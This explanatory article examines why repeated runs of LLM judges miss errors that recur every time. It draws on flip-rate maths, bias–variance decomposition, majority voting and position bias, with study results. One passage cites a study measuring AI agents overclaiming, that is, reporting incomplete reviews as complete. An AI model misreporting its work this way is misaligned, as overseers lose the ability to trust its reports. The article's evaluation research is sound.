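# Consistently wrong items in LLM evaluation: why repeated judging misses them, and what item response theory and audits can do

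## What does it mean for a judge to be consistently wrong on an item?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models in place of a human reviewer. A judge is consistently wrong on an item when it keeps returning the same incorrect verdict. Running the judge again can reveal mistakes that vary between runs, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that repeat every time.

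Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe such a case from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the errors. A user wanted to know how much people pay, on average, to build a second floor onto a house. After looking up three passages, the system replied that it could not work out the cost from them. But one passage gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot, so the annotators marked the reply as contradicting its source. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge the reply alone and asked, in three independent runs, whether it contained an error. The judge found none in any run. The reply reads well, and a cautious assistant should decline to guess when it lacks the facts. When the researchers added the passages to the prompt, the same judge flagged the reply and cited the price range. A team with only the first three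 runs would have recorded a pass with full agreement.

### Items, verdicts and reference labels

An item is one input to the judge, and the verdict is the judge's decision on it. In pass/fail grading, the item is a single output. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses the SummaC benchmark, where the judge reads a news article and a summary and decides whether they are consistent. One item pairs an article about a white humpback whale off New South Wales with a summary about a whale captured off the Western Isles, so the right verdict is "inconsistent".

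In pairwise comparison, the item is a question with two answers, and the judge's verdict is either that one answer is better or that they tie. Judges can also give marks on a scale, which a pass mark turns into verdicts. The choice of format matters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judges compare pairs of good answers and also mark each answer separately out of ten. The judges often picked a winner even when their own marks for the two answers hardly differed. Some pairwise items may therefore have no correct winner.

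A verdict counts as wrong when it differs from the reference label, which is the verdict that the evaluators treat as correct. A set of reference labels makes an answer key. Most reference labels come from people, but some follow from how the item was built. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short answers to science questions by including some statements from a ten-point checklist and omitting others, which fixed the correct verdict on every point in advance. One answer, about refrigerators, never mentions an expansion valve, but the judge credited it with mentioning one. The judge got the other nine points right.

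False passes like that one are typical, although a judge can also fail good work repeatedly. Over the 180 answers for which it returned usable verdicts, Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the absent points and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. The imbalance is milder in *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, where roughly 60 to 65% of the three best judges' errors were acceptances of a wrong answer.

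Human labels also contain errors. Haldar and Hockenmaier point to SummEval, a set of rated summaries whose expert raters reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.41 in their first round and 0.71 in their second. If we score a judge against labels like these, some of the errors we count will be the raters' errors.

### Repeats, flips and temperature

A repeat is another run of the same judge on the same item with the same prompt. A flip is a change of verdict between repeats. Flips happen because a language model normally picks each token, a word or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. A single verdict is therefore a sample from the verdicts the judge could give.

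Teams repeat judgments to measure how much their results vary between runs, and to replace a single judgment with a majority vote. Voting helps somewhat. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's SummaC experiments, the majority vote of three runs beat the average single run by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points of balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

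Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token, reduces flips but doesn't eliminate them. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined a safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set its judge's temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0, and disagreement on single borderline items reached about 50% over 20 identical runs. With the temperature at zero, one or two of seven borderline items still flipped, even when Tamba forced the model to take the top token at every step. Some models don't allow a temperature of zero. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer have a temperature setting, and the GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic grading for student notebooks, require a temperature of at least 1.

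A model that always picks the most likely token can still give different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. The difference usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the text then continues differently.

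The company sent one model 1,000 identical requests for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman, all at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. A judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict can diverge in the same way. Anthropic warns in its documentation that identical inputs at temperature zero may produce different outputs.

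If a judge's verdicts did not vary at all between runs, each item would get the same verdict every time, right or wrong, and repeating the judgment would add no information.

A repeat here means running the judge again with the same prompt and the same order of answers, since changing either tests something else. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), identical reruns of the judge at temperature zero agreed on outcomes with a kappa of at least 0.91, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered agreement to 0.68. The flip rate here is the chance that two repeats on an item disagree, whereas Yagubyan uses the term for the share of runs that go against the majority. An item that splits 43 to 7 over fifty runs has a flip rate of 14% by Yagubyan's definition and about 24% by the one used here. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between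 runs, so Yagubyan's figures mix chance with the effect of order.

### The four cells

Once a team has run the judge several times on each item, it can send the items whose verdict flipped to human reviewers. Call this list the flip queue. It is useful because an unstable verdict is a good reason to check an item. Sorting items by whether the verdict is stable and whether it is right shows what the queue leaves out. For an unstable item, "right" refers to the judge's most frequent verdict. The counts below are for a hypothetical ten repeats of each item.

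| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Correct ten times out of ten. Outside the flip queue, and no harm done. | Wrong ten times out of ten. Outside the flip queue, and the error stands. |
| Unstable | Correct seven times out of ten. In the flip queue. | Wrong seven times out of ten. In the flip queue. |

The flip queue covers only the bottom row, so a reviewer could check all of it without a mistake and never see a consistently wrong item, because those are in the top row. The top row can also contain many more items. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when a judge assessed 774 agent runs eight times each, 91.1% of the runs got a unanimous verdict. The paper concludes that sampling noise did not produce its main finding, and the evidence supports that. But the evidence doesn't show how many of the unanimous verdicts belong in the right-hand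 column.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew a similar distinction between stable and unstable errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, which studied models that answer trivia and science questions. They call an error self-consistent when 15 random samples all mean the same as the model's wrong answer at temperature zero, and inconsistent otherwise. Their paper does not apply this distinction to judges, but the extension is small because a verdict is also an answer to a question. The problem is worse for judges that grade pass/fail. A model that knows nothing about a trivia question may give different wrong answers across runs, but a pass/fail item has only one wrong verdict, so a judge that is wrong on every run gives the same verdict every time.

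Whether a judge looks stable also depends on the number of repeats. A judge that errs on 90% of repeats will give three wrong verdicts in a row 73% of the time, and ten in a row 35% of the time. Three passes in a row on the second-floor reply are therefore good evidence that the judge strongly tends to pass it, but weaker evidence that it would always do so.

### Reliability, validity and confidence

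In the science of testing, the two properties in the table are called reliability and validity. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, defines reliability as the consistency or reproducibility of a measurement procedure. Validity is whether the procedure measures what it should. Repeated judging provides evidence about reliability.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, shows that a judge can be highly consistent and still inaccurate (the title uses "reliability" in its everyday sense, closer to validity). Nine people and two small LLM judges marked 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each LLM judge marked every answer three times. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave exactly the same mark all three times on 97.3% of the answers. A team that had only these repeated marks would have thought it an excellent judge, but its marks were about 23 points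 too high on average and their correlation with the human marks was 0.275. The human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, so disagreement among them does not explain the gap. Both LLM judges are weak by current standards, and the gap may not be the same size for better ones.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid judge as one that keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and changes it when an edit alters that quality. The study asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At settings where the judges kept their verdicts through 94.5% of the harmless edits, they responded to only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Such stability is easy to mistake for good judgment. Repeating a fixed prompt is an even weaker check because it measures sampling noise, as Zhu points out, and the judge's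 accuracy can't be determined without reference labels.

People often call a stable verdict confident, but the word has several meanings. It can mean that the judge gives the same verdict across repeats, that the model assigns high probability to the verdict's tokens, or that the judge reports high confidence when the prompt asks for a label or number. A judge can be confident in one of these senses and not in another. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, the judge attached a confidence label to each question it graded, and over five runs on unchanged homework, 7.9% of those labels changed for GPT-5 and 9.7% for GPT-5-mini. Below, "confident" means agreement across repeats unless stated otherwise.

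### Four causes of a stable disagreement

Suppose now that a judge returns "pass" on all ten repeats and the reference label is "fail". Any of four things may have happened.

- The error is peculiar to this judge, and other capable judges get the item right.
- Most judges make the same error. The second-floor reply probably belongs here as long as judges see the reply alone, because, as Kumar and colleagues argue, no amount of capability recovers a distinction that the input does not contain.
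- The reference label is wrong. An annotator slipped, or somebody built the item badly, and the judge has it right.
- Competent people disagree about the item. The label then records one defensible opinion and the judge returns another.

An item is consistently wrong in the strict sense only if its label is correct and the judge makes an error, either one peculiar to that judge or one that most judges share. The ten verdicts look the same in every case, so repeating the judgment more times will not help distinguish the cases. Distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the judge, such as a different model's verdict, a second look at the label or the opinions of several reviewers.

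A shared error is hard to tell apart from a wrong label, because in both cases the other judges agree with the first one and disagree with the label. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has this problem. Several LLM judges repeated errors that another model had made with high confidence, by that model's own confidence score. On one reading, the score reflects how clearly the criterion's wording points to a single answer, so every judge that follows the wording reaches that answer and misses a label that departs from it. If so, the fault might lie with the judges, the label or whoever wrote the criterion, and a vote among models cannot show which. Someone has to reread the item to work out what the criterion was supposed to mean.

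## Why does repeating the judgment not reveal the error?

Let p be the chance that a single run of the judge gives the wrong verdict on a particular item. p is close to 0 for an item the judge nearly always gets right and close to 1 for a consistently wrong item. The formulas below assume that the judge chooses between two verdicts and that repeats are independent, meaning that one run's outcome doesn't affect the next. Independence can fail in practice. For example, a provider may store the answer to a request and return the stored copy when the same request arrives again, in which case ten repeats amount to one run.

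### Flip rates at p and 1-p

Two repeats disagree when one is wrong and the other is right. Either repeat can be the wrong one, and each case has probability p(1-p), so the flip rate is 2p(1-p). This rate is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 50% when p is 0.5. Ayyagari (2026) gives the formula in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a study that ran four judges ten times on every item at temperature zero.

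The formula gives the same result if we swap p and 1-p, so a judge that errs on 1% of repeats of an item has the same flip rate, 1.98%, as a judge that errs on 99% of them. Counts from real runs have the same symmetry. Ten repeats make 45 pairs, and if a of the ten verdicts are wrong, a(10-a) of the pairs disagree. Nine pairs, or 20%, therefore disagree whether one verdict is wrong or nine are.

An item enters the flip queue if its verdict changes at least once across k repeats. If the judge is wrong with probability p on each independent repeat, all k verdicts are wrong with probability p^k and all are right with probability (1-p)^k, so the chance of a flip is 1 - p^k - (1-p)^k. With ten repeats and p = 0.98, that is about 18%, so an item that the judge gets wrong 98% of the time stays out of the queue about four times in five.

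| p | Flip rate | Any flip in 10 repeats | Any flip in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 2.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 3.9% | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 18.0% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

A hundred repeats would bring most of the items with p = 0.98 into the queue, but also most of the items with p = 0.02, and a decent judge has many more of those. With enough repeats, every item whose verdict can change would enter the queue, and the team would be back to reviewing nearly the whole set. An item whose verdict never changes would stay out of the queue no matter how many times the team repeats the judgment.

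### What averaging removes

Teams also average repeats, hoping that the errors will cancel out. Score a wrong verdict as 1 and a right one as 0, so that a perfect judge averages 0 on the item. The average of k repeats has an expected value of p and a variance of p(1-p)/k, which makes its expected squared error

p² + p(1-p)/k.

The first term is the squared bias, where bias is the judge's systematic tendency to err on this item. The second is the variance, which comes from chance and is the only term that contains k. With p = 0.9, the squared error is 0.90 for one run, 0.819 for ten and 0.811 for a hundred, and it can never go below 0.81. Averaging works well with p = 0.1, where ten repeats cut the squared error from 0.10 to 0.019.

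*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias and variance of models that score their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. Here, p is the chance that a model scores an incorrect solution at least as high as a correct one. The researchers estimated p for every such pair by running the scoring procedure 20 times at each level of compute. As compute increased, the variance generally fell, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. The bias could fall because the researchers averaged the scores before comparing them, so extra scoring changed p itself. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that bias accounts for 91 to 99% of the error as compute grows.

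A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed a similar pattern. When it chose among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks, its accuracy levelled off about nine percentage points below a perfect selector's. Buvanesh and colleagues point out that variance vanishes as p approaches either 0 or 1, but bias vanishes only near 0. If variance falls but bias doesn't, the judge is becoming more consistent on the pairs it gets wrong as well as those it gets right.

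### Majority voting can entrench an error

Majority voting has the same limitation, and on some items it makes errors more likely. Suppose p = 0.9 and a team takes the majority of five repeats. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of the verdicts are wrong, which happens with probabilities of 7.3%, 32.8% and 59.0%. The vote is therefore wrong 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for a single run. If the team stores only the majority verdict, it also discards the occasional correct verdict that would have put the item in the flip queue.

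Voting moves the result for each item toward the verdict that the judge gives more often. Liu (2026) shows in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of items that the judge gets right more than half the time, with items it gets right exactly half the time counting for half. Liu also proves that a vote of three can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two runs disagree. In one test, a small Qwen model decided whether a sentence answered a question, and two runs disagreed on only about 0.6% of the examples. Even after allowing for sampling error, a vote of three could have raised accuracy by at most 0.46 percentage points. Voting can therefore do little to improve a very stable judge, whether its verdicts are right or wrong.

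Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that repeated voting can lower a judge's score. Each judge decided whether an AI agent's work met a single written requirement, and the researchers compared one vote with as many as nine. On coding tasks, five of the six judges scored between 0.6 and 4.0 points higher with nine votes than with one. The sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 0.6 points with three votes, but with nine it scored 3.6 points lower than with one.

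To explain the decline, the researchers separated the items that this judge got right in most of its nine runs from those it got wrong in most of them. In the second group, which made up 19.8% of the items, the share of correct verdicts fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero follows from how the group was defined, since it includes only items where the nine-vote majority is wrong. The 10.5% is more informative because it means that a single run got about nine in ten of these items wrong on average.

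*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) had already described such a rise and fall for question answering. More calls raise accuracy on easy questions and lower it on hard ones, so accuracy on a mostly easy set with enough hard questions first rises and then falls.

Repeats may be independent on any one item, but p varies from item to item, so errors cluster on certain items and a forecast that ignores these differences is too simple. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared the accuracy of juries made up of a single model with a forecast that treated all votes as independent. The forecast was off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 9.3 on another. Allowing for correlated errors reduced both figures to less than one point.

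Even a chart of accuracy against the number of votes (a voting curve), which requires an answer key, can hide consistent errors. For any odd number of votes, a judge averages one correct item on a pair where both have p = 0.5, and also on a pair where one has p = 0.1 and the other p = 0.9. Liu (2026) proves in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that symmetric differences of this kind are exactly the ones a voting curve cannot reveal.

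### The same verdicts under opposite labels

So far p has been a known number, but a team that only has repeated judgments can't calculate it. The team can estimate r, the chance that the judge returns "pass" on an item. p equals r if the item deserves to fail and 1-r if it deserves to pass. More repeats make the estimate of r more precise, but they don't show which case applies.

Two hypothetical worlds can have the same judge, the same items and the same verdicts on every run, but different reference labels. In the first, the judge agrees with the label on every stable item. In the second, all of those labels are reversed, so the judge is wrong on every stable item. The judge doesn't see the labels, so reversing them doesn't change its verdicts. Any statistic that a team computes from the repeats alone therefore has the same value in both worlds, which means that the repeats do not identify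 the error rate in the statistical sense. The argument also works if only some of the stable items have reversed labels, which is the more realistic worry.

The same applies to more sophisticated statistics. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) ran three small judges 100 times on each prompt and computed McDonald's omega, a coefficient from psychological testing that measures how consistently repeated measurements reflect a single underlying quantity. At temperature zero the outputs were identical, so omega was 1, its maximum, for every judge on every benchmark, and it would have been 1 even if every verdict had been wrong. They warn that consistent replication does not guarantee reliability, and recommend taking many samples at higher temperatures. This exposes chance variation hidden at temperature zero, but it doesn't supply the missing labels.

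Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, gives the example of a classifier that labels four of ten items a and the other six b. Anywhere from zero to four of the a labels could be correct, and anywhere from zero to six of the b labels, so 35 results are consistent with what we have seen, from ten right to none right. Corrada-Emmanuel also notes that if two experts disagree, they can't both be fully correct, but if they agree completely, we can rule nothing out. Likewise, we can rule nothing out when two repeats of a judgment agree. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), which takes the same approach with several judges, states that only ground truth can establish that agreeing judges are correct.

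### A running example of 1,000 items

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 items ten times each. Its verdict varies on 60 items, never splitting five to five, and the majority verdict is wrong on 24 of them. On the other 940 items the verdict never changes, and it is wrong on 47 of them.

| | Items | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Never flipped | 940 | 47 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 71 | 7.1% |

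A reviewer who works through the whole flip queue without a mistake corrects 24 of the 71 errors, or 34%. Accuracy rises from 92.9% to 95.3%, and the other 47 errors remain.

The team knows from its repeats that 60 items flipped and 940 didn't, and from its review that 24 of the 60 were wrong. It doesn't know that 47 of the 940 stable items, or 5%, are also wrong. The judge could have returned the same 10,000 verdicts if that number were 0 or 300. The team can't apply the 40% error rate from the review queue to the stable items, because flipped items are a different kind of item. To estimate the error rate among stable items, someone has to label some of them, for instance in an audit sample.

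### Stable verdicts are usually right

A team with limited time has reason to review unstable verdicts rather than stable ones, because stable verdicts are usually right. In the running example, stable verdicts are right 95% of the time, and an item in the queue is eight times as likely to be wrong as an item outside it. If the team can review only 60 items, the queue is a much better choice than 60 random stable items, which would contain about three errors.

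However, there are almost 16 times as many stable items as flipped ones, so even a low error rate among them can account for most of the errors. In this example, the queue would hold at least half of the errors only if the stable items had an error rate of about 2.6% or less. Some judges may be that accurate on some tasks, but a team can't tell from repeats whether its own judge is. The belief that stable verdicts are usually right comes from checks against labels, and those checks may have involved different judges and easier items.

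A judge that is stable overall isn't necessarily accurate either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in their study, with an agreement score of 0.992 between repeated runs. Its agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, was the third lowest, with a kappa of only 0.289. It also had one of the strongest tendencies to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. Such a preference can repeat perfectly as long as the answers stay in the same order.

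Judges also differ greatly in how often they change their verdicts, and so in how many items a team would review. Ayyagari saw Gemini 2.5 Pro change its verdict at least once on about 625 of 5,000 comparisons (12.5%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 19. Some of the difference may come from cached answers, because the study did not disable caching. A team using Haiku would have almost nothing to review, but that would not mean Haiku was accurate. The study did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so it offers no evidence about which judge made more errors.

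### What repeats do find

Repeats are good at finding close calls, meaning items on which the judge has no strong tendency either way. When p is 0.5, ten repeats show a flip 99.8% of the time. Yagubyan found that many questions had no flips at all, while others came close to a coin toss. The least stable questions were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning. The product p(1-p) is largest for close calls and equals the item information in the simplest model of item response theory.

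When the verdict on a real item changes between runs, the runs are often split fairly evenly. Among the comparisons on which Gemini's verdict changed in Ayyagari's study, only 26% had a single dissenting run out of ten, and half split three to seven or closer. Ayyagari treats inconsistent verdicts as a rough sign that two answers are similar in quality, but notes that an ambiguous prompt or variation in the judge's reasoning can also cause them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 43 of the 69 cases without a unanimous verdict depended on whether an agent had claimed that an incomplete review was complete or had merely failed to mention the gap. A reviewer who finds many cases that depend on the same distinction can rewrite the criterion to address it, which is more useful than settling the cases one at a time.

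Repeats also find failures that happen only occasionally. If something fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failure in N runs is (1-p)^N. For p = 0.02, the chance of missing the failure is 90% after five runs and 5% after 150. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested this in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, on models that answer potentially harmful requests rather than on judges. They gave a small Qwen model 5,694 prompts, five times each, and 4,923 prompts produced no unsafe reply. In a separate round of 150 runs per prompt, 790 of these produced at least one. The overall share of unsafe replies rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%, so the extra runs mainly helped identify which prompts could fail.

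A judge with p = 0.02 on an item makes the same kind of occasional error, and enough repeats will usually expose it. But the failure count in such a study depends on how replies are judged unsafe. Broadwater and Broadwater used an automatic labeler, which agreed with a human rater on 80% of 200 replies. If the labeler always misses a certain kind of unsafe reply, a prompt whose unsafe replies are all of that kind will appear safe after all 150 runs.

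## How common are stable errors?

To measure how often stable verdicts are wrong, researchers need repeated verdicts and correct reference labels for the same items. Few studies have both, since they often lack labels or run the judge only once. There is more evidence from question answering, where the model produces the answer itself and researchers can check it against an answer key.

### Wrong answers that repeat

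Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model repeats in all 15 random samples, on short questions from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). They sampled at a temperature of 0.5 from nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 series (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 series (1 to 70 billion). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

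If that pattern holds, repeated sampling becomes less useful for finding errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 400 errors and a larger one makes 200, and 100 of each model's errors are self-consistent. Repeated sampling would miss a quarter of the small model's errors and half of the larger model's.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether existing methods could pick out the wrong answers. One method, semantic entropy, samples ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. It is zero when all ten mean the same. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models and both question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54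 on self-consistent ones.

The second range follows largely from the definition. The researchers selected these errors because the samples all agreed, so their entropy is close to zero. Entropy can't fall below zero, and some right answers vary a little, which makes them look more likely to be wrong than the errors do. We should therefore expect an AUROC of about 0.5 or less.

The results for methods that don't compare samples are more informative. The average probability that the model gave its own tokens scored 0.65 to 0.86 on inconsistent errors but only 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations did best, with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones, but it needs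 labeled examples from the same question set to do that well. Adding a second model's activations helped further. So self-consistent errors are hard, though not impossible, to spot even with access to the model's internals.

The models in this study are small and old, and they were answering questions, not judging. Two newer studies of question answering suggest that the problem persists. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) examined whether reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more repetitive. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so Althoubi could compare the same weights in both modes. The comparison covered two model sizes and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem.

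Althoubi's measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the measure is

Σ n_a(n_a - 1) / (n(n - 1)),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. For example, if six samples are wrong, four of them saying 12 and two saying 15, then 7 of the 15 possible pairs match and the value is 0.47. Turning reasoning on raised the average in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it went from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The increase remained when Althoubi looked only at problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

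Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%. The models therefore made fewer errors, but the errors that remained were more alike. It isn't clear how far this applies to judges. With a pass/fail verdict, two wrong verdicts always match, so Althoubi's measure would be 1 with or without reasoning. The experiment doesn't measure what matters for a judge, which is whether reasoning pushes p, the chance of a wrong verdict on an item, toward 1 on the items the judge still gets wrong.

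*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) comes closer to counting errors among stable answers. Students on a graduate course ran models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question at a temperature of 1.0. One benchmark was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. On this benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them.

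By these figures, a team that trusted every answer with at least 80% agreement would miss about 70% of GPT-4.1's errors and just under half of GPT-4.1-mini's. The GPT-4.1 figure uses the 52% of all cases in which its majority answer was wrong (0.77 × 0.48 / 0.52). GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1-mini but slightly less accurate.

Agreement of 80% is a looser standard than stability, though, because up to ten of the 50 answers can differ. A flip queue that takes any item with a single flip would catch some of these errors. Some of the errors may also be in the answer key, since Ding found questions that looked ambiguous or mislabeled, including one that models consistently answered against the key. Even so, on 28% of the questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got high agreement on a wrong answer. The students wrote their own prompts, so these errors didn't depend on one wording.

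Ding also checked newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 of the questions ten times each and reached 80% agreement on 88% of them. Its agreed answer was wrong on 36% of those, which accounts for about 15 of its roughly 20 errors. The exact rate deserves little weight because the sample is tiny and an overall accuracy of 58% looks low for this model. But the result suggests that high agreement on wrong answers isn't limited to older models.

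### A preference for one position

Part of the agreement in Ding's study had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across orders on only 56% of the questions. Judges that compare two answers can also be sensitive to order, and the evidence for this comes from judging tasks.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes, in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks, with the temperature set to zero. To test repeatability, they turned off caching and ran each judge three to five times per item. They then measured test-retest reliability, the agreement between repeated runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. To measure position bias, they showed each pair of answers in both orders and calculated how far the share of choices favoring the first answer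 was from one half.

On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human preference labels, two judges had both a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and a bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125.

A judge can easily be consistent and wrong. For example, a judge might pick whichever answer comes first when two answers seem close. Given two such answers, X and Y, it would pick X in all ten repeats with X first and Y in all ten repeats with Y first. The flip rate is zero within each order, but if X is better, all ten verdicts with Y first are wrong.

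*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) shows the same effect directly. Four small judges compared 100 pairs of answers again in the same order, and none changed a verdict. When the researchers swapped the order, each judge changed between 19 and 47 of its 100 verdicts. If one answer in a pair is truly better, a judge that changes its verdict after a swap must have been wrong at least once, and the repeats in this test did not reveal the error.

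Two judges can be equally repeatable but differ widely in accuracy and position bias, so a team can't choose between them from repeat runs alone. On JudgeBench, where the labels rest on objective correctness, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost identical test-retest reliability, at 0.979 and 0.978. But Qwen's verdicts matched the label on 64.5% of items and Gemini's on 96.4%. Swapping the order of the answers changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts and 2.0% of Gemini's.

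### Measured flip rates

Ayyagari's four judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, on prompts from two benchmarks. The table shows the judges' average flip rates over ten repeats at temperature zero.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | no complete run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
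| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

An item with p near 1 flips as rarely as one with p near 0, so this table alone doesn't justify choosing Haiku.

Another study suggests that Haiku would be the wrong choice, at least on hard items. Norman and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 matched the label on 92.0% of JudgeBench items and Haiku on 83.1%, even though Sonnet 4.6 flipped more than 25 times as often as Haiku on Arena-Hard. The two studies used different items and prompts, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it goes against the idea that the steadiest judge is the most accurate.

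Haiku's low rate may also be partly due to the set-up. In Ayyagari's pilot, which used 80 prompts and let the judges state their verdicts in free text, Haiku's flip rate was about 2.9%. In Norman and colleagues' tests, with caching off, Haiku was slightly less repeatable than the average judge. Cached answers may explain part of the difference. A flip rate depends on the judge, the prompt, the items and the service that runs the judge, so teams can't assume that a rate measured in one set-up will hold in another.

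As a rough substitute for human labels, Ayyagari wrote down 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, and checked whether the judges' overall results agreed. Eight of the 15 held for every judge in every run. On one of the others, Haiku ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite above the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred Flash in all ten and Sonnet 4.5 in nine. Repeating Haiku alone would have made its ranking look certain. (One of two corrections for answer length reversed Haiku's preference, so length may explain it.)

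All three judges with data contradicted two of the expected orderings, preferring Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4.5. These might be shared errors, or the expected orderings might be wrong, since both came from Ayyagari's opinion and not from a published ranking. The second preference is harder to interpret because Opus's answers were about 43% shorter and some judges reversed their preference after a correction for length. The first preference held after the same corrections.

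Yagubyan reports a mean flip rate of 13.6% for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, over 29 tasks with 50 runs each. That is higher than any rate in the table, even though Yagubyan counts only runs that go against the majority. If we ignore ties, a mean flip rate of 13.6% corresponds to a chance of about 14% to 24% that two runs disagree.

The temperature of 1.0, the closely matched answers and the shuffled order all push the flip rate up. Shuffling turns a preference for one position into flips, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate of zero in Ayyagari's set-up and close to 50% in Yagubyan's. Flip rates also differed greatly between tasks, which the mean doesn't show. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and 28% and 34% of the questions, respectively, never produced a flip. Yagubyan also had no human labels, so the study can't show how many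 of those stable verdicts were right.

### Errors among stable verdicts

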